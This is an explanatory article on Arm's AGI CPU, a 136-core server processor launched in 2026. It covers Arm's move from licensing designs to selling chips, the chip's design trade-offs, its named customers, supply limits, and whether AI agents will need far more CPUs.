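# Arm's AGI CPU: how a chip designer came to compete with its own licensees and with Intel and AMD

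## What did Arm sell before it sold chips?

Before it began selling finished processors in 2026, Arm Holdings, a British company founded in 1990, licensed its processor designs to other companies. They built the designs into their own chips and paid Arm a royalty for each chip they shipped. According to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), such chips ran more than 99% of the smartphones sold in the year to March 2026.

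On March 24, 2026, Arm announced the AGI CPU, the first chip it will sell itself. Despite the name, it is a general-purpose server processor for data centers. It competes with processors from Intel and AMD, and with chips that Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft build on Arm's technology and pay Arm royalties on.

### The processor in a server

A central processing unit (CPU) executes the instructions of a program. In an ordinary server, it does nearly all the work, including running the operating system, answering requests from the network and looking things up in databases. Servers for AI also hold accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which do the large volume of arithmetic an AI model requires. An accelerator cannot run a server alone, so a CPU feeds it data, schedules its work and passes on the results. Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, told the technology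 writer Ben Thompson in *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips* that he used to have to explain to investors why a data center full of GPUs needed CPUs.

Every CPU has an instruction set, the list of commands it understands. *Memorandum Opinion* (Noreika, 2025), a US district court ruling on one of Arm's licenses, describes it as the list that makes hardware and software compatible. Programmers usually write in a language such as C, and a compiler translates the program into the commands of one instruction set. The compiled program does not run directly on a processor with a different instruction set. A company that changes instruction sets therefore has to recompile its programs, test them and often tune them for speed. If it bought an old program from an outside supplier, it may not have the source code needed to recompile it.

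Intel's and AMD's server processors use the x86 instruction set. Decades of business software have been built for x86, which did much to keep rivals out. In the prospectus for its 2023 share listing, Arm acknowledged that a new architecture struggles to displace an incumbent that already has software and tools built around it. According to Thompson, Intel's engineers debated in the 1980s whether to abandon x86 for a simpler kind of instruction set, like Arm's. Pat Gelsinger, later Intel's chief executive, argued successfully for keeping x86 because Intel could build a faster x86 chip in the time it would take to move all the software.

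Phones, by contrast, had little old software to carry over, and they ran on batteries, so Arm's low power consumption mattered a great deal. Servers had old software to carry over and ran on mains power. Haas still concedes companies' older on-premises software to x86.

### Four ways to buy from Arm

Neither Arm nor most of its customers own chip factories. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC of Taiwan make the chips to order from finished designs. Under every kind of Arm license, the customer places the order, pays for it, and keeps any chips that don't sell. Arm collects its royalty on chips shipped, so it loses some income when a product sells badly but isn't left with unsold chips.

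Arm's products differ in how much of the design work Arm does. The dollar figures below come from a March 2026 investor presentation, in which Arm used a hypothetical $1,000 chip to show how this affects what it earns.

| What the customer buys | Who does the design work | Who pays the manufacturer | What Arm receives | Who carries unsold stock | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture license | Customer designs the cores and the chip | Customer | License fee and a royalty per chip | Customer | Qualcomm's own cores |
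| Core license | Arm designs the cores, customer the rest of the chip | Customer | License fee and a royalty of about $50 | Customer | Amazon's Graviton |
| Compute subsystem (CSS) | Arm designs and assembles most of the chip, customer completes it | Customer | License fee and a royalty of about $100 | Customer | Microsoft's Cobalt |
| Finished chip | Arm | Arm | The sale price, of which about $500 is gross profit | Arm | AGI CPU |

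Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, laptops and cars, signed an architecture license in 2013. The license lets Qualcomm design its own cores, the units inside a processor that carry out instructions, as long as they comply with Arm's instruction set. The two companies have since fought over it in court. Apple also designs its own cores, but few companies attempt it. In 2023, Arm expected new architecture licensees to become even rarer because designing a core is often not worth the effort. According to TechCentral.ie, a license for a complete core is worth considerably more to Arm than one for the instruction set alone, so Arm has its own reason to prefer fewer architecture licensees.

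A core license provides a ready-made core. Amazon, for example, builds its Graviton processors around cores from Neoverse, Arm's server family. Amazon decides how many cores to put on the chip, designs what surrounds them and orders the chips. Under the traditional contract, a customer pays a fixed fee for a single design. Larger customers, including Amazon and Microsoft, have moved to an annual subscription that covers most of Arm's catalogue, and Arm had 56 of these subscriptions in March 2026. Smaller companies pay a nominal annual fee to experiment, then a further fee for whatever they use in a final design.

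Arm also collects a royalty in each case. It is usually a percentage of the chip's selling price or a fixed sum per chip, and it rises with the amount of Arm technology inside. The $50 in the table corresponds to a rate of about 5%, which is high by Arm's past standards. Arm estimates that its royalties in 2022 came to about 1.7% of the value of all chips that contained its technology. Those chips include many old designs, and products released between 1990 and 2012 still brought in almost half of Arm's royalties in the year to March 2023.

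A compute subsystem includes much more than a core. Arm takes the blocks it used to license one by one, connects them with an on-chip network, and tests the whole design before delivery. Haas said a subsystem contains about 95% of the licensed design blocks on a chip. The customer still has to add controllers for memory and connections to other devices. Haas told Thompson that Microsoft's Cobalt was probably the first chip built this way, and compared a subsystem to a boxed Lego model and separate blocks to a bin of loose bricks. Some customers say using a subsystem saves them a year or more, mostly in testing.

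Testing is expensive, which helps explain why a customer would pay double the royalty. In its prospectus, Arm cited estimates from the consultancy IBS that designing a chip costs about $249 million on a 7-nanometer process and about $725 million on a 2-nanometer process, which is newer and has smaller transistors. Software, verification and checking licensed blocks make up 71% of the 2-nanometer figure. Arm can spread the cost of part of that work over many customers.

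Arm designs the whole AGI CPU and orders the chips itself. TSMC makes them, and a partner company helps Arm secure production capacity there. Arm sells only the processor, so buyers must find their own memory, which is scarce. Thompson remarked that Arm would have to introduce the term "inventory", and Haas added that product returns and failures at customers' sites would also be new to the company. According to the annual report, Arm now has upfront purchase obligations to suppliers and will end up with too many chips or too few if it misjudges demand.

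### Why buyers regarded Arm as neutral

More than 260 companies reported shipping Arm-based chips in the year to March 2023. They included direct competitors such as Qualcomm and MediaTek, as well as Intel and AMD. All of them could license from Arm without funding a rival, because Arm sold no chips. Arm earned royalties whichever of them won a sale. Physics World described how evenly Arm dealt with chipmakers and quoted Hermann Hauser, who called it the "Switzerland of semiconductors". Hauser co-founded Acorn Computers, one of the three companies that set up Arm.

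Arm takes two to three years to design a core, and its customers need another two to three to turn it into a chip, so they have to plan together well ahead. To do this, customers regularly gave Arm highly sensitive information, including their plans for future products. Arm's neutrality also made sharing this information less risky, because Arm had no competing products of its own.

Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion in 2020, but the sale never went through. The reaction to the deal showed how much chip companies valued Arm's licensing arrangement. TNW reported that they worried Nvidia would see new designs early, use them without paying for a license and undercut everyone else. Mark Lippett, head of the British chip company XMOS, feared that "equal access to that technology might no longer be available."

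Arm therefore stayed with SoftBank Group, the Japanese technology and investment company that had bought it in 2016 for £23.4 billion. SoftBank returned Arm to the stock market in 2023 but remains its controlling shareholder. SoftBank also owns Ampere, which designs Arm-based server processors, and Graphcore, which designs AI accelerators, and it is one of Arm's larger customers. In April 2026 Haas took on a second, part-time post as head of SoftBank Group International, which manages some of SoftBank's companies. Arm says it has policies for conflicts of interest but warns that unforeseen conflicts may arise.

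Within a week of the AGI CPU's launch, a participant in SoftBank Group's *Arm Business Briefing Q&A* (2026) called neutrality the beauty of Arm's business model and worried that Arm was now competing with Amazon and Google. Ian Thornton, Arm's head of investor relations, answered that the new chip had no connection with Ampere or Graphcore, and that Arm was entering a market its customers did not serve. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are hyperscalers, companies that run the very largest data centers, and they make Arm-based processors only for their own use. Customers can rent time on Amazon's Graviton, for example, but cannot buy one. Thornton said that companies such as Cloudflare and SAP had no supplier of Arm-based merchant server chips, which are sold to any buyer.

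That overstates the gap somewhat. Thornton acknowledged that Nvidia might be selling in this area, though mainly as complete systems, and Arm's prospectus had already named Microsoft and Oracle as cloud companies starting to use Ampere's processors. Arm-based merchant chips for servers existed, but there were few of them, and one of the suppliers now belongs to Arm's owner.

### Arm in servers, 2007 to 2026

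Arm began investing in server technology in 2007. In 2009 James Hamilton, an engineer at Amazon, was writing about Arm as the next general-purpose server processor. But Arm took more than ten years to start gaining market share, which it blamed on the lack of existing hardware and software to build on. Developers had little reason to adapt server programs for machines that hardly anyone owned, and without those programs, buyers had little use for the machines.

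Some efforts failed even after conditions improved. Nuvia, a start-up led by former Apple engineers, began working with Arm on a server processor in February 2019. Qualcomm bought Nuvia in March 2021, and the server chip was dropped, according to trial testimony that Noreika summarized.

Haas credits two changes. Red Hat, which supplies the Linux operating system to businesses, released an Arm version reliable enough for companies' daily operations, in about 2018 or 2019 by his account. Amazon also introduced its Graviton chip, which Haas dates to 2019, though according to the prospectus Arm entered cloud computing in 2018. Amazon had an advantage over independent chipmakers because it was its own first customer and did not have to persuade anyone else to buy. Its cloud also hosted many newer programs that were easier to move to Arm because they were written for Linux and had no old x86 code.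 Amazon claimed that Graviton delivered up to 40% better performance for the price than comparable x86 systems.

Arm's growth in servers was slow at first. SoftBank Group wrote in its 2021 annual report that Arm-based server chips were beginning to ramp up from low numbers. Arm estimated its share of the cloud computing market at 7.2% at the end of 2020 and 10.1% at the end of 2022. Those figures include networking chips as well as the main server processors, so they are only a rough guide to Arm's position against x86.

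Other large buyers followed Amazon. Google developed Axion and Microsoft developed Cobalt. Nvidia, whose accelerators had relied on x86 processors to manage them, designed an Arm-based CPU, Grace, to sit beside its GPUs. Hamilton, by then a senior vice president, said in a statement for Arm's launch announcement that Graviton powered most of the computing capacity Amazon added in 2025. That figure covers only new capacity at one company and excludes Amazon's older x86 servers.

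Arm was meanwhile taking on more of its customers' work. When it presented compute subsystems to investors before its 2023 listing, they first asked whether it would compete with its customers. Haas replied that customers would buy a subsystem if it helped them and otherwise would not. He now accepts that the subsystems were "a big step" towards selling chips.

The last step began as a licensing deal. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was considering a compute subsystem for its own processor, then asked Arm to build the whole chip and agreed that Arm could also sell it to others. Haas told Thompson that these discussions took place around mid-2025. They had probably started earlier, because van Gerven (2025), in *Reports*, relayed accounts from the *Financial Times* and Reuters in February 2025 that Arm would sell a server processor, with Meta as its first major customer. Reuters had also seen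 evidence that Arm was recruiting executives from its licensees.

Van Gerven noted that Arm had consistently denied any move into hardware. Thirteen months later, Arm announced the AGI CPU. It still offers licenses and compute subsystems alongside the chip.

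## What is the AGI CPU, and who has ordered it?

The AGI CPU is a server processor with up to 136 cores. Arm built it from two copies of CSS V3, one of its compute subsystems, and did the finishing work that it normally leaves to licensees. Arm uses "AGI" only as a brand. In AI research, the letters stand for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, but the chip is not an AI system.

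Arm gave the main specifications at the launch in March 2026. It explained many of its design decisions in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference where companies present new processors to engineers.

### Two chiplets and 136 cores

The cores sit on two chiplets, separate pieces of silicon that share one package. Tom's Hardware's *Arm details AGI server CPU with two 70-core N3P chiplets* (2026) reports that each chiplet has 70 Neoverse V3 cores and 50 billion transistors. Digital Citizen's *Arm AGI CPU Packs 136 Neoverse V3 Cores* explains that Arm disables four of the 140 cores, leaving 136, to improve yield, the share of manufactured chips good enough to sell. A small flaw can ruin a core, and the spares let Arm switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. On a flawless chip, about 3% of the cores go unused. Arm also sells versions with 128 and 64 cores, which could use chiplets with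 more faults.

Each chiplet has its own memory controllers and connections to other devices. AMD, Intel and Nvidia put those parts on chiplets separate from the cores. In Arm's layout, a core can fetch data from its own chiplet's memory without going through a second piece of silicon, and Arm says this takes under 100 nanoseconds. Notebookcheck specifies that this figure applies to local memory, so data attached to the other chiplet takes longer to arrive. Tom's Hardware says the rivals separate the parts to fit more computing capacity into one package, so Arm also gave up some ability to add computing capacity.

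The link between the chiplets adds delay but should rarely run out of capacity. It has 16 modules of 16 lanes, and each lane carries 32 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1 terabyte (TB) a second in each direction. The memory on one chiplet can supply less than half of that.

TSMC makes both chiplets on N3P, a version of its 3-nanometer process. ServeTheHome's *Arm's AGI Data Center CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calls the process proven and suggests that Arm either did not want to risk using the newer 2-nanometer process or could not get access to it. A proven process lowers the risk of a failed production run, which matters for a company's first chip, but Arm went without the newer process's smaller transistors.

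Arm also limited the chip's clock speed. With every core busy, the chip runs at up to 3.2 GHz, and the largest version peaks at 3.5 GHz. ServeTheHome reported that Arm chose not to use transistors for higher speeds in order to save energy. A faster clock would help most with tasks that software cannot divide among many cores.

Each core runs one thread, or stream of instructions, at a time, according to Circuit Digest's *Arm AGI CPU Debuts with 136 Cores, Focuses on AI Infrastructure*. Many x86 server cores use simultaneous multithreading (SMT) to run two threads at once. When one thread waits for data, the other can use the idle circuits, so SMT usually increases the total work a core does. But the two threads share the same circuits and cache, the small, fast memory next to the core, so each runs more slowly than it would alone, and its speed depends on what the other is doing. Arm accepted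 lower throughput per core to make each thread's speed more predictable.

On Arm's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in July, Haas argued that many single-threaded cores suit AI agents, because operators can give each job its own core and the software is simpler. Each core has 2 megabytes (MB) of private cache, but the jobs are not completely isolated, because all the cores share the main memory and another 128 MB of cache. Arm included hardware that divides these shared resources between programs so that a busy one cannot leave too little for the rest.

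### Memory and connections

The processor has 12 memory channels, which are separate paths to the memory modules. With DDR5-8800, the fastest memory it supports, each channel makes 8,800 million transfers of 8 bytes a second. That gives 844.8 gigabytes (GB) a second for the whole chip, or 6.2 GB a second for each of 136 cores. Arm rounds the per-core figure to 6 GB in its product brief.

| Version | Top clock speed | Arm's figure per core | Calculated, DDR5-8800 | Calculated, DDR5-6400 |
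|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 cores | 3.5 GHz | 6 GB/s | 6.2 GB/s | 4.5 GB/s |
| 128 cores | 3.5 GHz | 6.3 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s | 4.8 GB/s |
| 64 cores | 3.7 GHz | 13 GB/s | 13.2 GB/s | 9.6 GB/s |

The last column matters because buyers will not always get the top speed. Tom's Hardware reported in August that DDR5-8800 memory was not yet on the market. Even when it is, the chip can run it at full speed only with one module on each channel. With two, the memory slows to DDR5-6400, according to ServeTheHome, and the chip loses 27% of its bandwidth. Arm lists a maximum of 6 TB of memory per processor. With 256 GB modules, that requires two on every channel, 24 in total, so a buyer who installs the maximum gets the slower speed.

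Twelve memory channels is also fewer than Arm's main rivals were planning. In March, ServeTheHome's *Arm AGI CPU launched establishing Arm as a silicon provider* predicted that Intel and AMD would release 16-channel platforms with faster memory modules later in the year. At equal memory speed, 16 channels provide a third more bandwidth, but they require a more complicated circuit board and four more modules per processor, which is a drawback while memory is scarce. Arm compromised on twelve channels and offers the 64-core version for buyers whose programs need more bandwidth per core.

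The chip connects to accelerators, network cards and storage through 96 lanes of PCIe 6.0, a recent version of the standard connection inside servers. Each lane carries roughly 8 GB a second in each direction, so together they carry about 770 GB a second each way, close to the memory bandwidth. ServeTheHome reported that Arm aimed for this match. An accelerator typically uses 16 lanes, so the chip can connect six at full width if nothing else needs a connection.

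The same lanes support CXL, a standard that lets a processor use memory on an add-in device. Buyers can add memory this way, but it responds more slowly than modules attached directly to the chip and takes up lanes that an accelerator could have used.

Nvidia has a faster connection of its own, NVLink, and lets other companies attach their Arm-based CPUs to its accelerators through a program called NVLink Fusion. An analyst asked Haas in July whether a company selling only a CPU would be at a disadvantage against rivals that design a CPU and an accelerator together. Haas called NVLink Fusion very interesting but had nothing to announce for the AGI CPU.

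### What fits in a rack

The chip's thermal design power, the heat its cooling system has to remove, is 300 watts. That averages 2.2 watts per core, including each core's share of the memory controllers and connections. Operators can change the 300-watt preset within a range.

Arm's reference server is a thin blade that holds two separate computers, each with one processor. The launch slides by the head of Arm's cloud AI business, *Mohamed Awad Arm Everywhere Presentation* (Awad, 2026), describe a standard air-cooled rack with 30 of these blades. They also include a liquid-cooled rack that Arm designed with the server maker Supermicro.

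| | Air-cooled rack | Liquid-cooled rack |
|---|---|---|
| Power limit | 36 kW | 200 kW |
| Servers × processors in each | 30 × 2 | 42 × 8 |
| Processors | 60 | 336 |
| Cores, at 136 per processor | 8,160 | 45,696 |
| Processor power, at 300 W each | 18 kW | 100.8 kW |
| Processors' share of the limit | 50% | 50.4% |
| Cores per kilowatt | 227 | 228 |
| Memory | More than 180 TB | More than 1,000 TB |

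The processors use about half the power in both designs. The other half, nearly 300 watts for each processor, has to cover memory, network cards, storage, cooling and losses in the power supply. It also gives operators some room to raise the processor's power setting.

Liquid cooling fits more than five times as many cores into a rack, but the number of cores per kilowatt hardly changes. The larger rack would therefore greatly help a data center short of floor space, while one limited by its electricity supply could run about the same number of cores either way. Supermicro has since added an intermediate design, a liquid-cooled rack with 128 processors, or 17,408 cores. Arm (2026) presented it at the October summit of the Open Compute Project, a group that shares server designs.

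The memory figures imply 3 TB per processor, or one 256 GB module on each of the 12 channels, so Arm appears to have planned these racks around full memory speed. The buyer has to obtain 720 of these modules to fill an air-cooled rack this way.

Arm also claims more than twice the performance per rack of x86 systems, an estimate that depends on which servers and programs Arm compared.

### Meta and the server makers

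The chip grew out of Meta's request that Arm build an entire processor instead of licensing Meta a subsystem. In *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, Awad called Meta the lead partner and customer and said the two companies were developing the chip together. Meta plans to use it for its apps and alongside MTIA, its own accelerators. Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, said it would fit much more performance into Meta's data centers and support "a multi-generation roadmap", so Meta appears to be planning for more than one chip.

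The arrangement gave Meta a say in the design without requiring it to run the whole project. It also gave Arm a large first customer, the same advantage Amazon had with Graviton.

Meta has also signed a multi-year agreement with Amazon for tens of millions of Graviton5 cores, according to Arm's July letter to shareholders (*Form 6-K*, 2026). It would take 73,500 AGI CPUs to provide ten million cores. Arm earns royalties on Graviton, but the deal shows that its closest partner was willing to get a very large amount of Arm-based computing from another supplier.

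Most other buyers will get the chip inside a server from an established manufacturer. ASRock Rack, Lenovo and Supermicro were taking orders for servers at launch, and Converge Digest's *Arm unveils AGI CPU, enters data center silicon with agentic AI focus* also listed Quanta as a manufacturing partner. The first models ranged from ordinary two-processor servers to a Supermicro machine with slots for eight accelerator cards. Arm planned to contribute its reference server, firmware and testing tools to the Open Compute Project so that manufacturers would not have to start from scratch. In October, Arm and Meta presented work on Yosemite V5, Meta's own rack design, for larger installations.

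### Customers and supporters

Arm has named at least twelve companies that plan to use the chip or are working with Arm to deploy it. The table combines the companies' own statements with Arm's statements about them.

| Announced | Company | Business | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Meta | Social media and AI | Its apps, and servers with its own accelerators |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | AI models | Coordinating large AI workloads |
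| March 2026 | Cerebras | AI accelerators | Managing accelerators |
| March 2026 | Cloudflare | Internet services | AI agents and general servers |
| March 2026 | F5 | Networking and security | No specific use given |
| March 2026 | Positron | AI accelerators | Servers with its accelerators |
| March 2026 | Rebellions | AI accelerators | Servers with its accelerators |
| March 2026 | SAP | Business software | AI-powered business software |
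| March 2026 | SK Telecom | Telecommunications | AI data centers, with Rebellions' accelerators |
| April 2026 | Verda | Cloud computing | Running AI agents alongside Nvidia systems |
| June 2026 | Oracle | Cloud computing and databases | Its cloud service |
| June 2026 | ByteDance | Social media and AI | No specific use given |

These companies are not all equally committed to the chip. Meta said it had worked on the chip in order to deploy it. OpenAI said the chip "will play an important role in our infrastructure", and SK Telecom included it in its data center plans. The head of Cerebras called Arm's move a positive step for the industry but did not mention a purchase. SAP praised the performance of its database on Amazon's Graviton and said the new chip extended that opportunity. None of the companies gave a quantity, price or delivery date in their launch statements.

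Arm's own descriptions varied too. In its launch press release, Arm said that other customers and leading manufacturers had "committed for production", while Awad's announcement called the same companies launch partners. Awad also counted more than 50 companies that supported Arm's move into chips, including cloud companies, memory makers and manufacturers. Some of them pay Arm for designs or supply parts to it. Their support does not mean that they ordered anything.

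Verda, a European cloud company, had more definite plans. Arm (2026) announced in April that Verda would deploy the chip alongside Nvidia's current systems and its forthcoming Vera processors. Vera is also Arm-based, so Verda is buying from both Arm and one of Arm's licensees.

The next two names, Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emerged at Computex, the computer trade show in Taiwan. The title of Awad's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure joins the Arm AGI CPU ecosystem* is vague about Oracle's role, but Haas confirmed both companies as customers, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Oracle are using Arm's in-house AGI CPU*. By the autumn, Arm was announcing that the chip was "coming to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure". ByteDance is also designing its own processors as an alternative, The Next Web noted, some on Arm's instruction set and some on RISC-V, an open instruction set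 that anyone can use without paying Arm.

The best evidence of actual orders came with Arm's results on November 4. Arm said it had purchase orders from several customers extending into calendar 2027, according to *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These are firmer commitments than what Arm had described in July, when it spoke of more than $2 billion in demand, a "pipeline", and customers "wanting to place orders". Arm did not name the customers, so it is still unclear how many of the twelve have placed purchase orders.

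### From launch to first deliveries

In March, Arm described the chip as production-ready and available to order. Converge Digest reported that early systems were available immediately and that broader deployments would follow in the second half of 2026. In June, The Next Web reported that the chip was already shipping to Meta, ByteDance and Oracle.

Arm's statements in July do not support that, at least for commercial shipments. Haas said initial product had reached multiple customers. Later in the same call, Jason Child, Arm's chief financial officer, said Arm would start shipping "at the end of this year". The two statements are consistent if the first units were for testing. Customers usually test a new server processor with their own programs before installing it in large numbers.

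Child did not say which year he meant, but in November Arm said the first commercial deliveries would come between January and March 2027, the last quarter of its fiscal year. On the July call, executives had discussed the chip's profit margins for "Q4 of this year", meaning the same quarter. Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, took Child to mean calendar 2026, and after Hot Chips in August Tom's Hardware also expected shipments in late 2026.

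This is a delay from the March schedule, under which broader deployments were due in the second half of 2026. Now even the first commercial deliveries will come after that. It is less clear whether the schedule slipped between July and November, because Arm may have been planning for the January quarter all along. Arm reported at Hot Chips that the processor worked as planned, so a serious design fault seems unlikely to be the cause. As of early December 2026, the AGI CPU has customers and test units, but commercial deliveries are not due to start until January at the earliest.

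### Limited supply

Arm could sell more chips than it can get made. By May, customers wanted over $2 billion worth across fiscal 2027 and 2028, but Arm kept its sales forecast at $1 billion because wafers, memory and packaging were short, according to StatementDog's *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language account of that month's earnings call. As of July, Arm had secured manufacturing capacity for only the first $1 billion.

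On the July call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked why Arm could not find supply for just $1 billion more in a market of about $50 billion. Haas replied that many companies were struggling to secure even $50 million of extra supply, and that CPU makers with their own factories could not meet demand either. A finished processor needs silicon wafers, a substrate to mount the silicon on, and time on test equipment, and a shortage of any of these can delay the whole order. In September, *Arm CEO* (Holloway, 2026) reported that Haas still considered supply the constraint. By November, Arm was more confident of reaching $2 billion and was expanding capacity.

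As a licensor, Arm never had to buy wafers, but Wang (2026), in *Arm faces capacity squeeze as CPU demand tops US$2 billion*, described it as now competing directly for wafer and memory capacity. Some of that competition is with its own licensees. Nvidia uses the same N3P process for Rubin, its new generation of accelerators, according to The Next Web. Customers that cannot get enough memory may also delay taking processors that Arm has ready.

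Child expected supply to stay tight through calendar 2027. He expected it to loosen in 2028 and 2029, when he thought wafer capacity could grow by 70% to 100%, but Arm should be selling a different chip by then.

### The next chips

Arm has committed to at least two successors. Awad's roadmap at the launch placed the second chip in 2027 and the third at an unspecified later date, alongside two new compute subsystems, CSS V4 and CSS V5. Those dates are for first samples. The AGI CPU will have taken at least nine months to go from launch to commercial deliveries, so a second chip that is first sampled in 2027 may not arrive in volume until 2028.

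Arm has not published specifications for either chip. When an analyst asked about versions with 192 or 256 cores, Haas said the direction was clearly towards more cores and noted that Amazon's Graviton5 already had 192. Patrizio (2026), in *Arm expands AI chip push with Neoverse CSS N4 and AGI CPU*, reported in September that Arm's new CSS N4 subsystem for licensees supports PCIe 7 and LPDDR6 memory, both a generation newer than the technology in the AGI CPU. Licensees can therefore start designing chips with those features before Arm has delivered its own first processor in volume.

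## Do AI agents need many more CPUs?

Arm expects its chip to sell because of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by running code and using other software. It argues that agents need many more CPUs than chatbots do, and that they need a new kind of CPU. There is fairly good evidence for the first claim, though not enough to support Arm's forecast, and only weak evidence for the second.

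### One task, step by step

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent why last month's sales total looks wrong. The model, which runs on accelerators, can't access the sales records directly, so it writes a short program to fetch and total them. A CPU runs that program.

| Step | Where it happens | The accelerator, for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the manager's question to the model | CPU | Waits |
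| Read the question and write a program | Accelerator | Works |
| Start an isolated environment | CPU | Waits |
| Run the program | CPU | Waits |
| Look up the sales in a database | CPU and storage | Waits |
| Send the result back to the model | CPU and network | Waits |
| Read the result, then answer or ask for another step | Accelerator | Works |

A sandbox, or isolated environment, keeps faulty or malicious code away from other programs. Arm says its chip can create a sandbox in up to 45% less time than AMD's EPYC 9965. An agent may repeat the middle steps dozens of times before it answers, so small delays add up.

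While one task waits for a CPU, the accelerator can work on other users' tasks. It goes idle when too many tasks need a CPU at once. Arm's *CEO Keynote* illustrated this with a slide showing a fully loaded CPU, 28 queued requests and two GPUs at 0% utilization, but the slide was a drawing and did not report test results.

In a press session that Arm (2026) transcribed, Awad described three places for CPUs in an AI data center. Some sit in the same server as the accelerators and manage them. Others fill dense racks nearby, where they run tools and the software that chooses which model to call. The rest handle the extra traffic that agents send to ordinary applications and network equipment. Operators can therefore add CPUs for agents without redesigning their accelerator servers.

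### From 30 million to 120 million cores

At the launch, Haas forecast that an AI data center drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would go from 30 million CPU cores to 120 million. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) estimates that such a site holds 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators. That is 50 to 60 cores per accelerator today, and Haas's forecast would raise the ratio to between 200 and 240 if the number of accelerators stayed the same.

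Arm's slides support the forecast mainly with the claim that agents use more than 15 times as many tokens as people do. The slides don't show how 15 times the tokens leads to four times the cores. More tokens also mean more work for accelerators, which is a reason to build more data centers with the same mix of chips. The mix has to change only if agents need more CPU work per token. They probably do, since a chatbot can often answer without running any tools, but token counts don't measure this.

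Meeting the forecast would also take a lot of power. The table shows how much power would be needed if AGI CPUs provided all the cores, counting first only the processors and then whole racks at their 36-kilowatt limit.

| | 30 million cores | 120 million cores |
|---|---|---|
| 136-core chips | 221,000 | 882,000 |
| Power at 300 W per chip | 66 MW | 265 MW |
| Share of one gigawatt | 6.6% | 26.5% |
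| Air-cooled racks of 8,160 cores | 3,700 | 14,700 |
| Power at 36 kW per rack | 132 MW | 529 MW |
| Share of one gigawatt | 13% | 53% |

The rack figures are probably a little high, because operators rarely run a rack at its limit, but they include the memory and network cards that every server needs. Burke (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, also used the 36-kilowatt figure in *Arm’s $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design* and concluded that CPUs would take most of the data center's power. Burke suggested that Arm's forecast might reflect the unusual needs of Meta's recommendation systems.

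A data center with a fixed power supply would have to give up accelerators to power these CPUs. Moving to 120 million cores would leave 21% less power for everything else based on chip power alone, or 46% less based on rack limits. The trade is worthwhile only if a shortage of CPUs would otherwise keep at least that share of the accelerators idle. The site would also end up with two or three AGI CPUs for every accelerator.

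Other forecasters expect fewer CPUs than Arm does. The market research firm TrendForce expects servers to go from one CPU for every eight accelerators to one for every two, or even one for one, as 彦秋 (2026) reported in *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手*. Futurum expects a ratio close to one for one. Arm's starting point of 30 million cores is already about one CPU for every two accelerators, if each CPU has around 100 cores, as The Next Platform assumes, so the low end of TrendForce's forecast is roughly where Arm thinks the industry is today. Part of the gap may arise because TrendForce counts the CPUs inside AI servers, while Arm counts the cores in a whole data center.

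Haas said the challenge was to fit four times as many cores into the same power budget. The AGI CPU doesn't achieve that. The Next Platform calculated that Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P draws 3.9 watts per core, compared with 2.2 for Arm's chip. Thirty million of those Intel cores would draw 117 megawatts, and 120 million Arm cores would draw more than twice that.

The price of the processors is less of an obstacle. Drew Henry, who runs Arm's robotics and automotive business, told investors that comparable x86 chips cost just under $2,000 and that the AGI CPU was probably not far from that, according to Arm's transcript. At $2,000 each, the extra 661,000 processors would cost about $1.3 billion. Haas put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at roughly $50 billion, so an operator might be willing to spend another 3% to keep its accelerators busy. The cost of memory would be much harder to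 accept, because the additional processors would need almost eight million modules, with one on each processor's 12 channels.

Haas told the same investors that Arm "may be under-calling" the fourfold increase. The power figures suggest that fourfold is too high for a typical AI data center, unless its accelerators spend a lot of time waiting.

### How much of the work falls on the CPU

In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) measured how long five kinds of agent spent on the CPU steps on two systems. One combined a 64-core Intel Xeon with an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The other had Nvidia's 72-core, Arm-based Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the H200. The energy column covers the second system and counts only the energy used above idle.

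| Agent's task | Main tool | Tool's share of time, Xeon system | Tool's share of time, Grace system | CPU's share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | Search through 115 GB of text | 81–83% | Up to 89% | 61% |
| Chemistry, large molecules | Calculating molecular shapes | 85% | 88% | 35–60% |
| Web research | Summarizing pages | 48–55% | 40–45% | 42–57% |
| Programming | Running code | 25–38% | Up to 65% | 10–33% |
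| Mathematics | Calling an online calculator | About 12% | About 23% | 11–18% |

The range of CPU use across tasks matters more than the highest figure. An agent that searches a large collection of documents spends most of its time on the CPU, while one that sends sums to an online calculator hardly uses the CPU. The split varied even within chemistry, where an agent working on medium-sized molecules spent most of its time on the model instead.

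Some of the researchers' choices raised the CPU's share. The document search was exact, which takes far more computing than the approximate methods many companies use. The web agent summarized pages with a conventional program on the CPU, though a language model could have done it on the GPU. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and larger models would have taken longer to run on the GPU. Two of the five researchers also work for Intel, which sells CPUs. Burke cites an even higher peak of 90.6%, also from Georgia Tech and Intel, but a peak is a poor guide to how many CPUs a whole data center needs.

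The programming results help Arm's case most, because coding is already a common job for agents. Running code took up to 38% of the time on the Xeon system and up to 65% on the Grace system, whose faster GPU finished the model's part sooner. If accelerators keep improving faster than CPUs, tools will take up a growing share of each task's time.

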